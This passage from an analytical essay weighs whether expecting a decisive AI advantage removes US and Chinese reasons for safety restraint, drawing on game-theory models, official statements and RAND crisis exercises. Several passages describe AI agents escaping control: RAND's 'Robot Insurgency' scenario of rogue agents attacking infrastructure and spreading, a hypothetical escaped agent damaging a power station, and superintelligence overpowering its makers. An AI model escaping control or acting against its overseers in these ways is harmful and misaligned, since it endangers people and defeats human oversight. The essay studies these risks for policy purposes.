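Fearon thinks a nearly perfect missile defence is even less likely. Attackers can use decoys, send more missiles, or use ones that change course unpredictably. They can also avoid missiles altogether. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A state could hide small nuclear devices near an enemy's ports or smuggle them into its cities, as traffickers do with drugs. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

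A believer might answer that a superintelligence would find the smuggled bombs too, or think of a method that no human can imagine. Fearon replies that if we assume AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no defence is worth discussing, and people should fear their own government getting such power as much as they fear China getting it. He makes one exception, for AI that can control people's minds, but considers this fanciful.

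Fearon shows that a state which takes the threat seriously has many ways to protect its ability to retaliate, but not that it will adopt them in time. He grants that AI might make a first strike more effective against forces as states deploy them today. He expects the threatened state to respond, as states have before, with new weapons and new ways of hiding them, which would be expensive and possibly dangerous. His argument would be much less reassuring if AI improved so fast that a state had a few months rather than a few years to respond.

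Fearon argues more convincingly that good ideas take time to become weapons. A state with a brilliant design for a drone swarm still has to build factories, make thousands of small production decisions and train its forces to use the drones. Each step involves people and organisations with different interests. AI might speed up much of this work, but probably not as much as it speeds up research done entirely on computers.

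### Leads that fall short of decisive

Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival much better than they protect its lesser interests. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker one. He compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the outcome depends heavily on how much each side cares about the dispute.

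AI could therefore still help a state win territory that its rival doesn't value enough to risk a nuclear war over. Fearon's examples include AI that improves conventional missile targeting, which could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A successful attack would be a terrible loss for the United States and above all for Taiwan, but both great powers would survive and have to deal with each other afterwards.

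Mateusz considers a case where the United States could eventually defeat China in a war, but with sizeable losses, or could negotiate much better terms. Neither advantage would let it dictate the result. If the United States raced for a decisive advantage and gained only one of these, it might end up in another armed standoff, with better weapons on both sides.

### Nobody can be sure of winning

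The technology researcher Eric Drexler accepts that explosive progress in AI might one day let one side dominate the other, but he argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no state can be confident of being that side.

Researchers keep finding methods that need less computing power than expected, so an advantage in chips may not last. States also can't know how much their rivals have found out. In 2023 the United States discovered that Chinese hackers, in an operation called Volt Typhoon, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. Weapons often perform unexpectedly in war, and two sides that both use AI might fight with tactics nobody has seen before. Using AI for AI research makes all this harder to predict because it makes sudden leaps more likely.

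This uncertainty gives a state reason to prefer cooperation. Drexler worries that if the uncertainty disappeared, a state convinced, even wrongly, that it was losing might turn to extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, Karl Mueller similarly argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, regardless of what it can actually do. Fearon's case against a disarming strike would therefore calm a crisis only if the frightened government accepted it.

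Drexler's argument is weaker against someone who expects the other side to race regardless. A state can be very unsure of winning and still prefer a 60 per cent chance to a 40 per cent one, as in RAND's one-shot model. Uncertainty reduces the value of racing only if the state has an alternative that protects it from losing.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Most recent estimates put Chinese AI models about six to nine months behind American ones, close to the seven-month average from Epoch AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months. David Sacks, former White House chief adviser on AI, said in June that the United States was six to nine months ahead, according to Axios' *China's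 AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

The gap between US and Chinese models varies with the task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, about matched the overall ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber operations, it was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old. A model can match an older one and still be well behind the newest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, released in China in July, performed significantly below the most recent frontier models.

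A developer can narrow the gap in test scores while staying about as many months behind. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed US models by 15 per cent early in the year, 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent by the autumn. On the LiveBench test, DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. When the best models approach the maximum score on a test, a better model can't score much higher, so a difference of two points might still represent months of work.

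All these comparisons use released models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds about two months to the American lead, which is the author's own estimate.

ChinaTalk also considers how much of China's progress depends on following the United States. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. It calculates that Chinese companies recover about half of that lead through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one.

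American companies are now trying to block distillation, and the gap could widen to as much as nine months, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). But a follower can also learn from published research, hire people or steal a model. If the leader's discoveries keep helping the follower, a lead is hard to extend beyond a certain point.

### Why a gap in months is not enough to go on

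The same lead in months can mean very different gaps in ability. Suppose AI speeds up AI research tenfold once it reaches a certain level, and the United States gets there seven months before China. By the time China reaches that level, the United States will have made as much progress as it would previously have made in 70 months, or nearly six years. If China's research then speeds up by the same factor, China stays seven months behind, but the gap in ability is ten times as large as before. If China has too few chips to speed up as much, the gap in months grows too.

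This is why Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could be decisive. But the United States would also have to turn its better AI into something that could defeat China. If a defence against Chinese missiles took three years to build, China would have had its own rapidly improving AI for 29 months before the defence was ready, and could use that time to find a way around it. A Chinese submarine that survived a first strike could also destroy American cities without any AI.

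Whether a lead in AI is decisive depends on what the leader can do with it, not just on how long it is. The United States led the Soviet Union by four years in nuclear weapons and still couldn't end the rivalry. A seven-month lead might be enough if AI could quickly find and disable every Chinese weapon, but without that ability even a seven-year lead might not be.

Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer, and that most American policies seem to assume a larger lead is always better. To say how large a lead is enough, policymakers would have to know how quickly a lead in AI becomes a usable weapon and how much of China's nuclear force would survive an attack, and tests of language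 models measure neither.

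## What Washington and Beijing say they expect from AI

Leaders who expect AI to settle their rivalry for good have less reason to hold back today. Outsiders can't observe that expectation, so they have to infer it from speeches, published plans, the agreements leaders make, the chips they let a rival buy, and how experienced officials behave in simulated crises.

### The American race to win

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI policy *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Its opening lines, quoted by Asia Times, describe a race for "global dominance" that the United States and its allies must win, as the United States won the space race. David Sacks, then advising Trump on AI, also said he wanted the country to win an AI race, according to AFP's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* (2025).

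The prize described in the plan is more modest than its language suggests. According to the plan, the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This is an ordinary first-mover advantage, which a rival could later take away. Trump's preface, quoted by Carvao (2025), refers to breakthroughs that could "reshape the global balance of power", which implies that more than one power would remain. The space race is also an odd model for a final victory, since the Soviet Union remained a dangerous rival for two decades after Americans landed on the Moon.

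Trump has come closer than the Action Plan does to describing a contest with a final winner. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told reporters at the White House on 20 November 2026, "Whoever wins SI wins." "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the administration now uses for AI in general, so he may not have meant AI vastly better than people. He also didn't explain what the winner would get or when.

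He has rejected slowing down just as bluntly. In September, around the time he and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). By November he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd reports. This objection is economic and would apply even if nobody could win the race.

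Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead" because Chinese models are dangerous and the best protection is for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. By this reasoning, the United States would have to keep advancing even while it leads.

### Speed as military policy

The most explicit American statement about safety is in a Pentagon memo on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), in which Hegseth wrote on 9 January that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, but in AI research it means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. If he meant this, he was telling commanders to accept AI that may not do what they want so that they can have it sooner.

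The instructions that follow fit this reading. AI suppliers must make their latest models deployable within 30 days of public release. The list of possible "blockers" includes testing and certification, alongside contracting and hiring. Officials must weigh risks as if the country were at war. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't set by law.

Thirty days is very little time for the realistic testing that the Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons requires. But the memo covers office software as well as weapons. One of its seven leading projects gives commercial AI models to three million military and civilian staff, and a new model that drafts reports needs less testing than one that selects targets.

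Hegseth expects military AI to be "a race for the foreseeable future", with no stated end point, and to change warfare over the next decade. A long rivalry like this can make restraint worthwhile in the yearly testing game, but he concludes that "speed wins". He wants to update systems faster than an enemy can adapt, and he doesn't consider whether the enemy might slow down if the United States did.

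Hegseth's conclusion is rational if he expects rivals to skip their tests whatever the United States does. He believes that the United States has combat data from two decades of operations that no other military can replicate. If that data gives the United States a lasting lead, it has less to fear from retaliation. The memo is therefore good evidence that expecting a long rivalry does not by itself make a government careful, though it gives little reason to think the Pentagon expects AI to end the rivalry.

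### China's timetable for adoption

Chinese official texts emphasise using AI much more than winning a race. The State Council's "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and for China to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035. It covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation, but sets no goal of reaching AGI before the United States.

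China does want to lead, though. Its 2017 national AI plan aims to build a first-mover advantage and make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. SCSP (2025), an American group that advocates stronger technology policy, points to two Beijing institutes that openly aim to build AGI. One of them, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, says it wants safe and controllable systems. These institutes show that part of the Chinese state takes AGI seriously, but not that China's leaders expect it to end their rivalry with the United States.

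China argues in its proposals for global governance that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and it objects to exclusive blocs. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Such proposals assume that many countries will still be developing AI for years. But China trails the leader by several months and has trouble buying the best chips, so it would have reason to make these proposals whatever it believed about AGI.

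Chinese defence documents describe a gradual change too. The 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as approaching and set a goal of building world-class armed forces by mid-century. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage. But some Chinese military thinkers have imagined a more abrupt change. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American analyst Elsa Kania described People's Liberation Army writers who anticipated a point when combat would become too fast for humans to follow.

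Participants in an expert discussion organised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) cautioned against describing US-Chinese competition as a simple or symmetric race, and the official texts support this. But the asymmetry doesn't help much if only one government expects a long competition, because mutual restraint requires both to expect one.

### Agreements that assume a later meeting

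The two governments have nevertheless continued to plan for a shared future. They held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so in their public accounts of the meeting.

The Trump administration has since pursued its own talks. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the September 2026 summit in Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed at the summit to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S.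 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

By 11 November, Bessent was describing the dialogue as established, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They were still setting up the channel for promptly warning each other about serious incidents.

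Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). It remains unclear whether officials held the promised session of the dialogue separately from the summit.

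The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting is vaguer. According to a report by the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent's wording varied. He spoke first of "any military decisions", then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

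Under the narrower version, an officer could approve an operation and then let autonomous weapons choose every target, so neither military would have to give up much speed. A breach would also be hard to prove, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a person or a program made a decision inside an enemy headquarters.

The incident channel would require even less of either military, but it could be more useful. If an American AI agent escaped and damaged a Chinese power station, a quick warning might persuade China that the damage was an accident rather than an attack. In a repeated game with errors, this could stop one mistake from setting off a long punishment. But the warning would help only if China believed it, and an attacker might send the same message.

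Dealings like these imply that both governments expect to be talking next year, but not that either expects to be dealing with an equal in 2040. A government that hoped to win a decisive strategic advantage in 2032 would still want to avoid an accidental war in 2027. Bessent seems to see no conflict between the two aims, since he described the human-control agreement and the race to stay ahead as separate matters. Trump announced the guardrails at the same press conference where he said that whoever wins AI wins.

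### Public words and private beliefs

Talk of a race appeals to voters and investors, helps to justify military budgets and may discourage a rival, so leaders have reason to use it even if they don't expect a final winner.

Talk of winning the AI race is weak evidence that leaders expect a decisive strategic advantage if leaders who don't expect one would talk in much the same way. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that American leaders expect such an advantage. If leaders who expect one would talk about winning the race 95 per cent of the time, and other leaders 70 per cent of the time, hearing such talk should raise the observer's estimate only to about 25 per cent.

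Decisions that require a government to give something up are better evidence of what it expects than its statements are. A government that expected AI to give one country control over the other within a few years should be very reluctant to sell AI chips to its rival. The United States tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, including on Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres, but The Straits Times reports that China could still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, under licence. Trump said that he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none, though he noted that China would then make its own.

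If 60 per cent of governments that expected a decisive advantage would ban all such sales, and only 20 per cent of other governments would, continued sales should lower the observer's estimate from 20 to 11 per cent. But Washington might also allow sales to keep China dependent on American technology, or to please Nvidia. The policy also isn't a clear guide to anybody's beliefs, because officials disagree about it. According to KJZZ, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent takes a harder line.

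China's chip purchases may also indicate that it expects a long competition. Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips, although he thought it was probably many years behind. If the Chinese government is encouraging this, it is accepting slower progress now to be less dependent later, which is sensible in a long competition but a poor plan for a race that ends in 2030. However, Bessent has an interest in playing down Chinese demand, and buyers may simply worry that the United States will cut off supplies again.

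### What American security experts told OpenAI

Interviews can get closer to what people believe, since speakers have less to gain from slogans. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) drew on conversations with senior figures in national security, economics and science. They thank 18 people, including the former national security adviser H. R. McMaster, two former deputy national security advisers and leaders of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

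None of them expressed confidence that they could predict the future or knew the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, described the problem as "massive uncertainty". He said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

Several interviewees thought the main difficulty would be adopting AI. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared a military that cannot absorb new technology to a person at a feast with his jaw wired shut. On this view, the two countries face a long contest over who can reorganise faster. But Pat Fitch of Los Alamos thought it mattered most to "get there first". A country that quietly used AI to develop fusion power or a $500 electric car could, in Fitch's words, "own the economy of the world". That would be an enormous lead,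 but the other side would still have its nuclear weapons.

Pruet and colleagues leave open whether AI could give a country a decisive advantage. If AI improves gradually as developers spend more on it, a country that is behind loses little by waiting. If it improves abruptly, a small lead might be decisive. They also consider "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas, such as cyber operations, but ordinary in others.

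One example from Pruet and colleagues shows how a gradual contest could become abrupt. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century's progress by 2040. Submarines designed to stay hidden for decades might then become detectable while the last of them were still entering service. The example is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows why an official can reasonably expect a long rivalry and still worry about a sudden break in it.

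They also suggest that uncertainty may be producing "false stability", because leaders who can't tell whether AI will transform war see no reason to take expensive action yet. Ignorance also made the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If today's calm depends partly on ignorance, convincing evidence that AI will be decisive could end it quickly.

The paper has serious limits as evidence of what governments believe. OpenAI is a competitor in the race, its staff chose which remarks to quote, and one of the 18 interviewees is its chief economist. Most of the former officials had left office by the time the paper appeared. The paper includes no count of how many interviewees expected a decisive advantage, and none of them speaks for China.

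### Simulated crises at RAND

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants consider what the United States should do in an imagined crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. Each session lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, who often play the president's senior security advisers. Halfway through, they receive news that usually makes the situation worse.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", which began in spring 2025. In the scenario, a massive cyberattack disrupts infrastructure across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the government learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

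The table shows who took part. The analysts came from RAND and other research organisations.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Other current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Participants' attitude to China depended on who they thought had attacked. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent China from moving against Taiwan or elsewhere. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They thought doing both would be very difficult, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

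This suggests that people in an American policy role can see a rival as a partner when the danger is clearly shared. It also shows how easily a mistake about the source of the danger could ruin that cooperation. A working incident channel would be most useful in the first week, before anyone knew what kind of crisis it was.

A second scenario, "Two Moonshots", bears more directly on belief in a final winner. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. Participants first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims that it has already achieved AGI and asks for government support.

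Participants disagreed about what would happen if China reached AGI first, and they wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a durable first-mover advantage. Those who expected this advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Participants' views about the advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

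This is the most direct evidence that expecting a lasting advantage is associated with less restraint, but it does not establish that one causes the other. RAND did not randomly tell some groups that the advantage would last and others that it would fade, so people who already favoured confronting China may have found the first-mover argument more convincing. The scenario also presented participants with an alarming Chinese programme and a deadline, which probably made waiting look worse than it normally would.

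RAND designed the exercises to find out what information, capabilities and plans a government would need, not to survey official opinion. In "Robot Insurgency", 33 of the 50 participants were analysts, and 11 of the 17 with government experience took part in the same run. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten later RAND exercises with 119 participants, but these concerned AI-generated viruses, not a race to AGI.

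Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that states could enter an all-out race if they expect whoever develops AGI first to gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. None of these exercises can show whether Xi or his advisers expect this. Almost all the evidence on the Chinese side comes from published documents and American officials' statements about Chinese behaviour.

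## Whether expecting a decisive advantage removes the reason for restraint now

If a government believes that AI will settle its rivalry for good some time in the 2030s, a short argument seems to leave it no reason for safety restraint today:

1. AI will give one of the two states a decisive strategic advantage.
2. From then on, the loser can't punish the winner for anything.
3. Promises about the last stage of the race are therefore worthless, and neither state has a reason to hold back in the last round before somebody wins.
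4. If restraint will fail in the last round anyway, neither state can threaten to withdraw it there. Restraint therefore fails in the round before as well, and in every earlier round back to the present.

This is the same backward induction that removed the reason for restraint in the ten-year testing game, with a final victory in place of a known last year. If both states are certain that one of them will win beyond challenge, know when it will happen, and face a prisoner's dilemma until then, neither has a reason for restraint now. No government has that much certainty, so whether the argument applies in practice depends on how much doubt is enough to preserve a reason for restraint.

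### Doubt about whether AI will settle anything

Restraint can last when the finishing date is unknown if no one is likely to win in any given round, as RAND's temporal race showed. It can also last, even when the date is known, if the rivals doubt that there will be a final winner.

Suppose State A and State B know that AI research will reach a turning point at the end of this year. There is a 50 per cent chance that one of them will then gain a decisive advantage. Otherwise, the rivalry will go on indefinitely. In the yearly testing game, a state that alone skips testing this year gains 2, but then loses 2 a year to permanent retaliation if the rivalry continues. At a discount factor of 0.95, those losses would be worth 38 today if the rivalry were certain to continue, so at a 50 per cent chance they are worth 19.

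Testing is still a much better choice. It stops being better only if the government is about 95 per cent sure that the turning point will end the rivalry. If both governments are less sure than that, restraint can hold even in the year before the turning point, so the unravelling never starts.

This assumes that skipping tests doesn't help a state win. That is roughly true for a drone swarm, since fielding one untested does little to bring AGI closer. But cutting safety work on the AGI project itself might help a lot. Suppose the winner will get 10 more a year than the loser, forever, and each state has an even chance of winning if neither cuts corners. The table shows a state's net gain if it alone cuts corners this year, again with a 50 per cent chance of a decisive advantage. A minus sign means a net loss.

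| Increase in the chance of winning | Next year valued at 0.80 | Next year valued at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −17 |
| 10 percentage points | 0 | −7.5 |
| 20 percentage points | 2 | 2 |
| 30 percentage points | 4 | 11.5 |

The more patient government has more reason to hold back in the first two rows, but more reason to cheat in the last. A government that cares about the distant future loses more when cooperation breaks down, but it also values a permanent victory more, much as in Skaperdas and Syropoulos's model of conflict. Asking leaders to think about the long term may therefore fail to improve safety, or even reduce it, if they believe a shortcut would greatly raise their odds of winning.

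Expecting a decisive advantage from AGI threatens restraint in AGI development much more than in ordinary military AI. A government could sensibly keep an agreement on testing drones while cutting corners on safety in its most advanced AI laboratory.

When two states have even odds of winning, both also have reason to want rules that would protect the loser, because either might need them. Once one state is clearly ahead, it has less to gain from such rules, so they are probably easier to negotiate early.

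### How long the winner stays out of reach

The argument also requires the loser to be permanently helpless. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a rival might expect an American advantage to be temporary, because the rival would eventually catch up in AI or gain some other strength. In that case, a promise from the winner would only have to hold until the balance changed, and the winner would have to consider what the rival might do afterwards.

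While the advantage lasts, though, reputation would only weakly restrain the winner, which might care little about future dealings. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Patell and Guest think the winner would still lose something by breaking its promises, since a country might prefer being admired and prosperous to ruling the world as a tyrant, but they doubt that this alone would be enough to restrain it.

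The prospect of a decisive advantage is the main difference between an AI race and the repeated dealings in which states can build a reputation for restraint. A state that has kept every agreement for twenty years has shown how it behaves when its rival can respond, but that record is much weaker evidence of how it would behave if no one could.

### Restraint without a future

Even if the winner could never be punished, a state might hold back because it fears the technology. If accidents are bad enough, the last round is a coordination game instead of a prisoner's dilemma, and both states can rationally choose to test their systems for safety.

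In the coordination version of the testing game, the states can also sustain testing before the final year. They can agree to test in the final year if both have tested until then, and otherwise to skip. Cheating in the year before would then lower a state's final-year payoff from 3 to −2, which is enough to deter cheating if the immediate gain is less than 5.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that fear of AGI won't stop anyone. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. The article argues that because both sides share the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize, the rational move is to ignore the risk and launch an unfinished system before the rival does.

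Whether it is rational to ignore the risk depends on what the rival would do otherwise. Suppose launching AGI now brings a 50 per cent chance of disaster, whoever launches it. If disaster is avoided, the state that launched gains 100 and the other loses 100. If neither launches, both get 0. When State A is certain that State B will launch if it doesn't, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent either way. Launching first then affects only which state gains if disaster is avoided, so State A launches however terrible the disaster would be.

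If State B might also hold back, State A can hope to avoid the disaster by waiting. The table shows how confident State A must be.

| Cost of a disaster to each state | State A should hold back if |
|---|---|
| 100, the same as losing | Never |
| 300 | State B is more than 50% likely to hold back |
| 1,900 | State B is more than 10% likely to hold back |

The suicide region therefore exists if leaders are nearly sure that the other side will go ahead, or if they consider defeat about as bad as extinction. Some leaders might see defeat that way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this attitude with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. But the fear that creates the suicide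 region is also a reason to find out whether the rival would really launch, and the article is right that building more chips won't reveal that.

Even in the last round, a state that discovers how to control a superintelligence has a selfish reason to share the method, because no state wants its rival to lose control of one. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a method for controlling AI may also make it more useful, in which case sharing it speeds the rival up.

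### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that these assumptions, which are supposed to justify a race, make racing self-defeating.

A system that could overpower every army on earth could also overpower its makers if they lost control of it. They would also be more likely to lose control. A decisive advantage probably requires extremely fast progress, since gradual progress would give other countries time to catch up or interfere. When progress is that fast, methods that control one generation of AI might fail on the next, with very little time to develop new ones. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over everybody else in their own country.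 That would make a coup much easier, so the United States could lose its democracy after winning a race it entered to protect democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, their name for the coordination game. In their example, each state gets 10 if neither develops superintelligence and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (These payoffs follow the paper's text. Its printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.) With the payoffs in the text, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too, so even very imperfect verification could be enough.

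In another example from the same paper, however, the United States does better to build superintelligence. It thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds one. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. Given the 10 per cent risk, it should hold back only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that China won't build one.

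The required confidence rises from 11 to 90 per cent because victory is valued differently in the two examples. In the trust dilemma, winning alone is only slightly better than a race that both sides join. In the other example, a victory with the AI under control is as good as peace. Katzke and Futerman have reasons to prefer the gloomier view, since a race might also cause a war or a coup. If the United States faced a 20 per cent chance of war and a 20 per cent chance of a coup, as well as its 10 per cent chance of losing control, and the three risks were independent, a race would go well only 58 per cent of the time. The United States should then build only if it thought China was more than 42 per cent likely to build.

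But a president who trusts his own officials and doubts that China would attack will keep using the lower figure. *The Manhattan Trap* shows that anyone who wants to race for a decisive advantage has to explain how the winner would survive winning, but it doesn't show that the leaders of either country see the choice as a trust dilemma.

### The commitment problem and preventive war

A state that expects to lose the race has another option besides racing or accepting defeat, which is to attack before its rival wins.

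Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) addresses why states fight even though war is destructive. Both sides could avoid the destruction by agreeing now to the division the war would have produced, so there is usually some agreement that both prefer to fighting. They may still fight if one side will later have the power and the motive to break the agreement, which is called a commitment problem. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can cause this problem even when neither side is mistaken about the other.

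Suppose two states divide benefits of 10 a year, and both value next year's payoffs at 0.9 times this year's, so all present and future benefits together are worth 100. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning everything, and each loses 10 in the fighting, so war is worth 40 to each state. Both would do better to split the benefits evenly in peace, which is worth 50 to each.

Now suppose that State A will be certain to win any war from next year on. The most it can give State B now is all of this year's 10. It can promise a fair share later, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep that promise, and State B can't force it to. State B therefore gets 10 by waiting and 40 by fighting, so it fights. A war begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later is a preventive war. A much smaller shift can cause one. In this example, State B fights if its chance of winning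 would fall from 50 per cent to below about 43.

If nuclear weapons raise each state's loss from war from 10 to 100, fighting now is worth −50 to State B, so it would rather lose its share of the benefits than attack. Preventive war between nuclear powers therefore makes sense only if a state fears something much worse than a bad bargain. Patell and Guest call this outcome "trampling", meaning that the winner uses its advantage to destroy the loser as an independent country.

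### Would anyone attack?

According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if one of three things were true. Its nuclear-armed rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. It might keep the project secret, but the data centres, energy use and supply chains would be hard to hide. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but that would require a race so close that the United States had no lead to use for safety work.

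Spying makes this worse, because the American lead disappears if China can steal the American system, and China has more reason to attack if it can't. Katzke and Futerman think a government in this position might launch a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike and hope the war stays small.

Rendall and colleagues take seriously the danger that states would attack a rival's AI programme, but give several reasons to doubt that they would. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders who have never dealt with one will probably dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop the programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. However, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving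 itself at explosive speed. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because a large share of the world's advanced chips is made there.

These doubts are strongest while leaders don't believe in a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman describe what well-informed leaders would do, while Rendall and colleagues partly describe how little today's leaders know. Their disbelief may be averting preventive war, but it also makes them less likely to guard against losing control of AI. A dramatic demonstration of AI's power could convince them, making both preventive war and precautions against losing control more likely.

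The chance that an attack would work matters as much as how likely leaders think they are to be trampled. Suppose State B values being trampled at −200 and attacking State A's data centres at −50, allowing for the risk of escalation. If the attack were certain to stop State A, State B should attack when it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 25 per cent. If the attack would succeed only half the time, that threshold rises to 50 per cent. If it would succeed less than a quarter of the time, State B should never attack, even if it is sure of being trampled. Spreading AI development over many sites, or keeping copies of trained models, could therefore reduce the temptation to attack. It would also make threats to attack less useful for deterring a race.

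### Promising not to use a lead

If fear of being trampled might cause a war, the leading state could try to convince its rival that it wouldn't trample anyone. Patell and Guest call this strategy "restraint". It differs from restraint for the sake of safety, because the leader could follow it while developing AI as fast as it liked.

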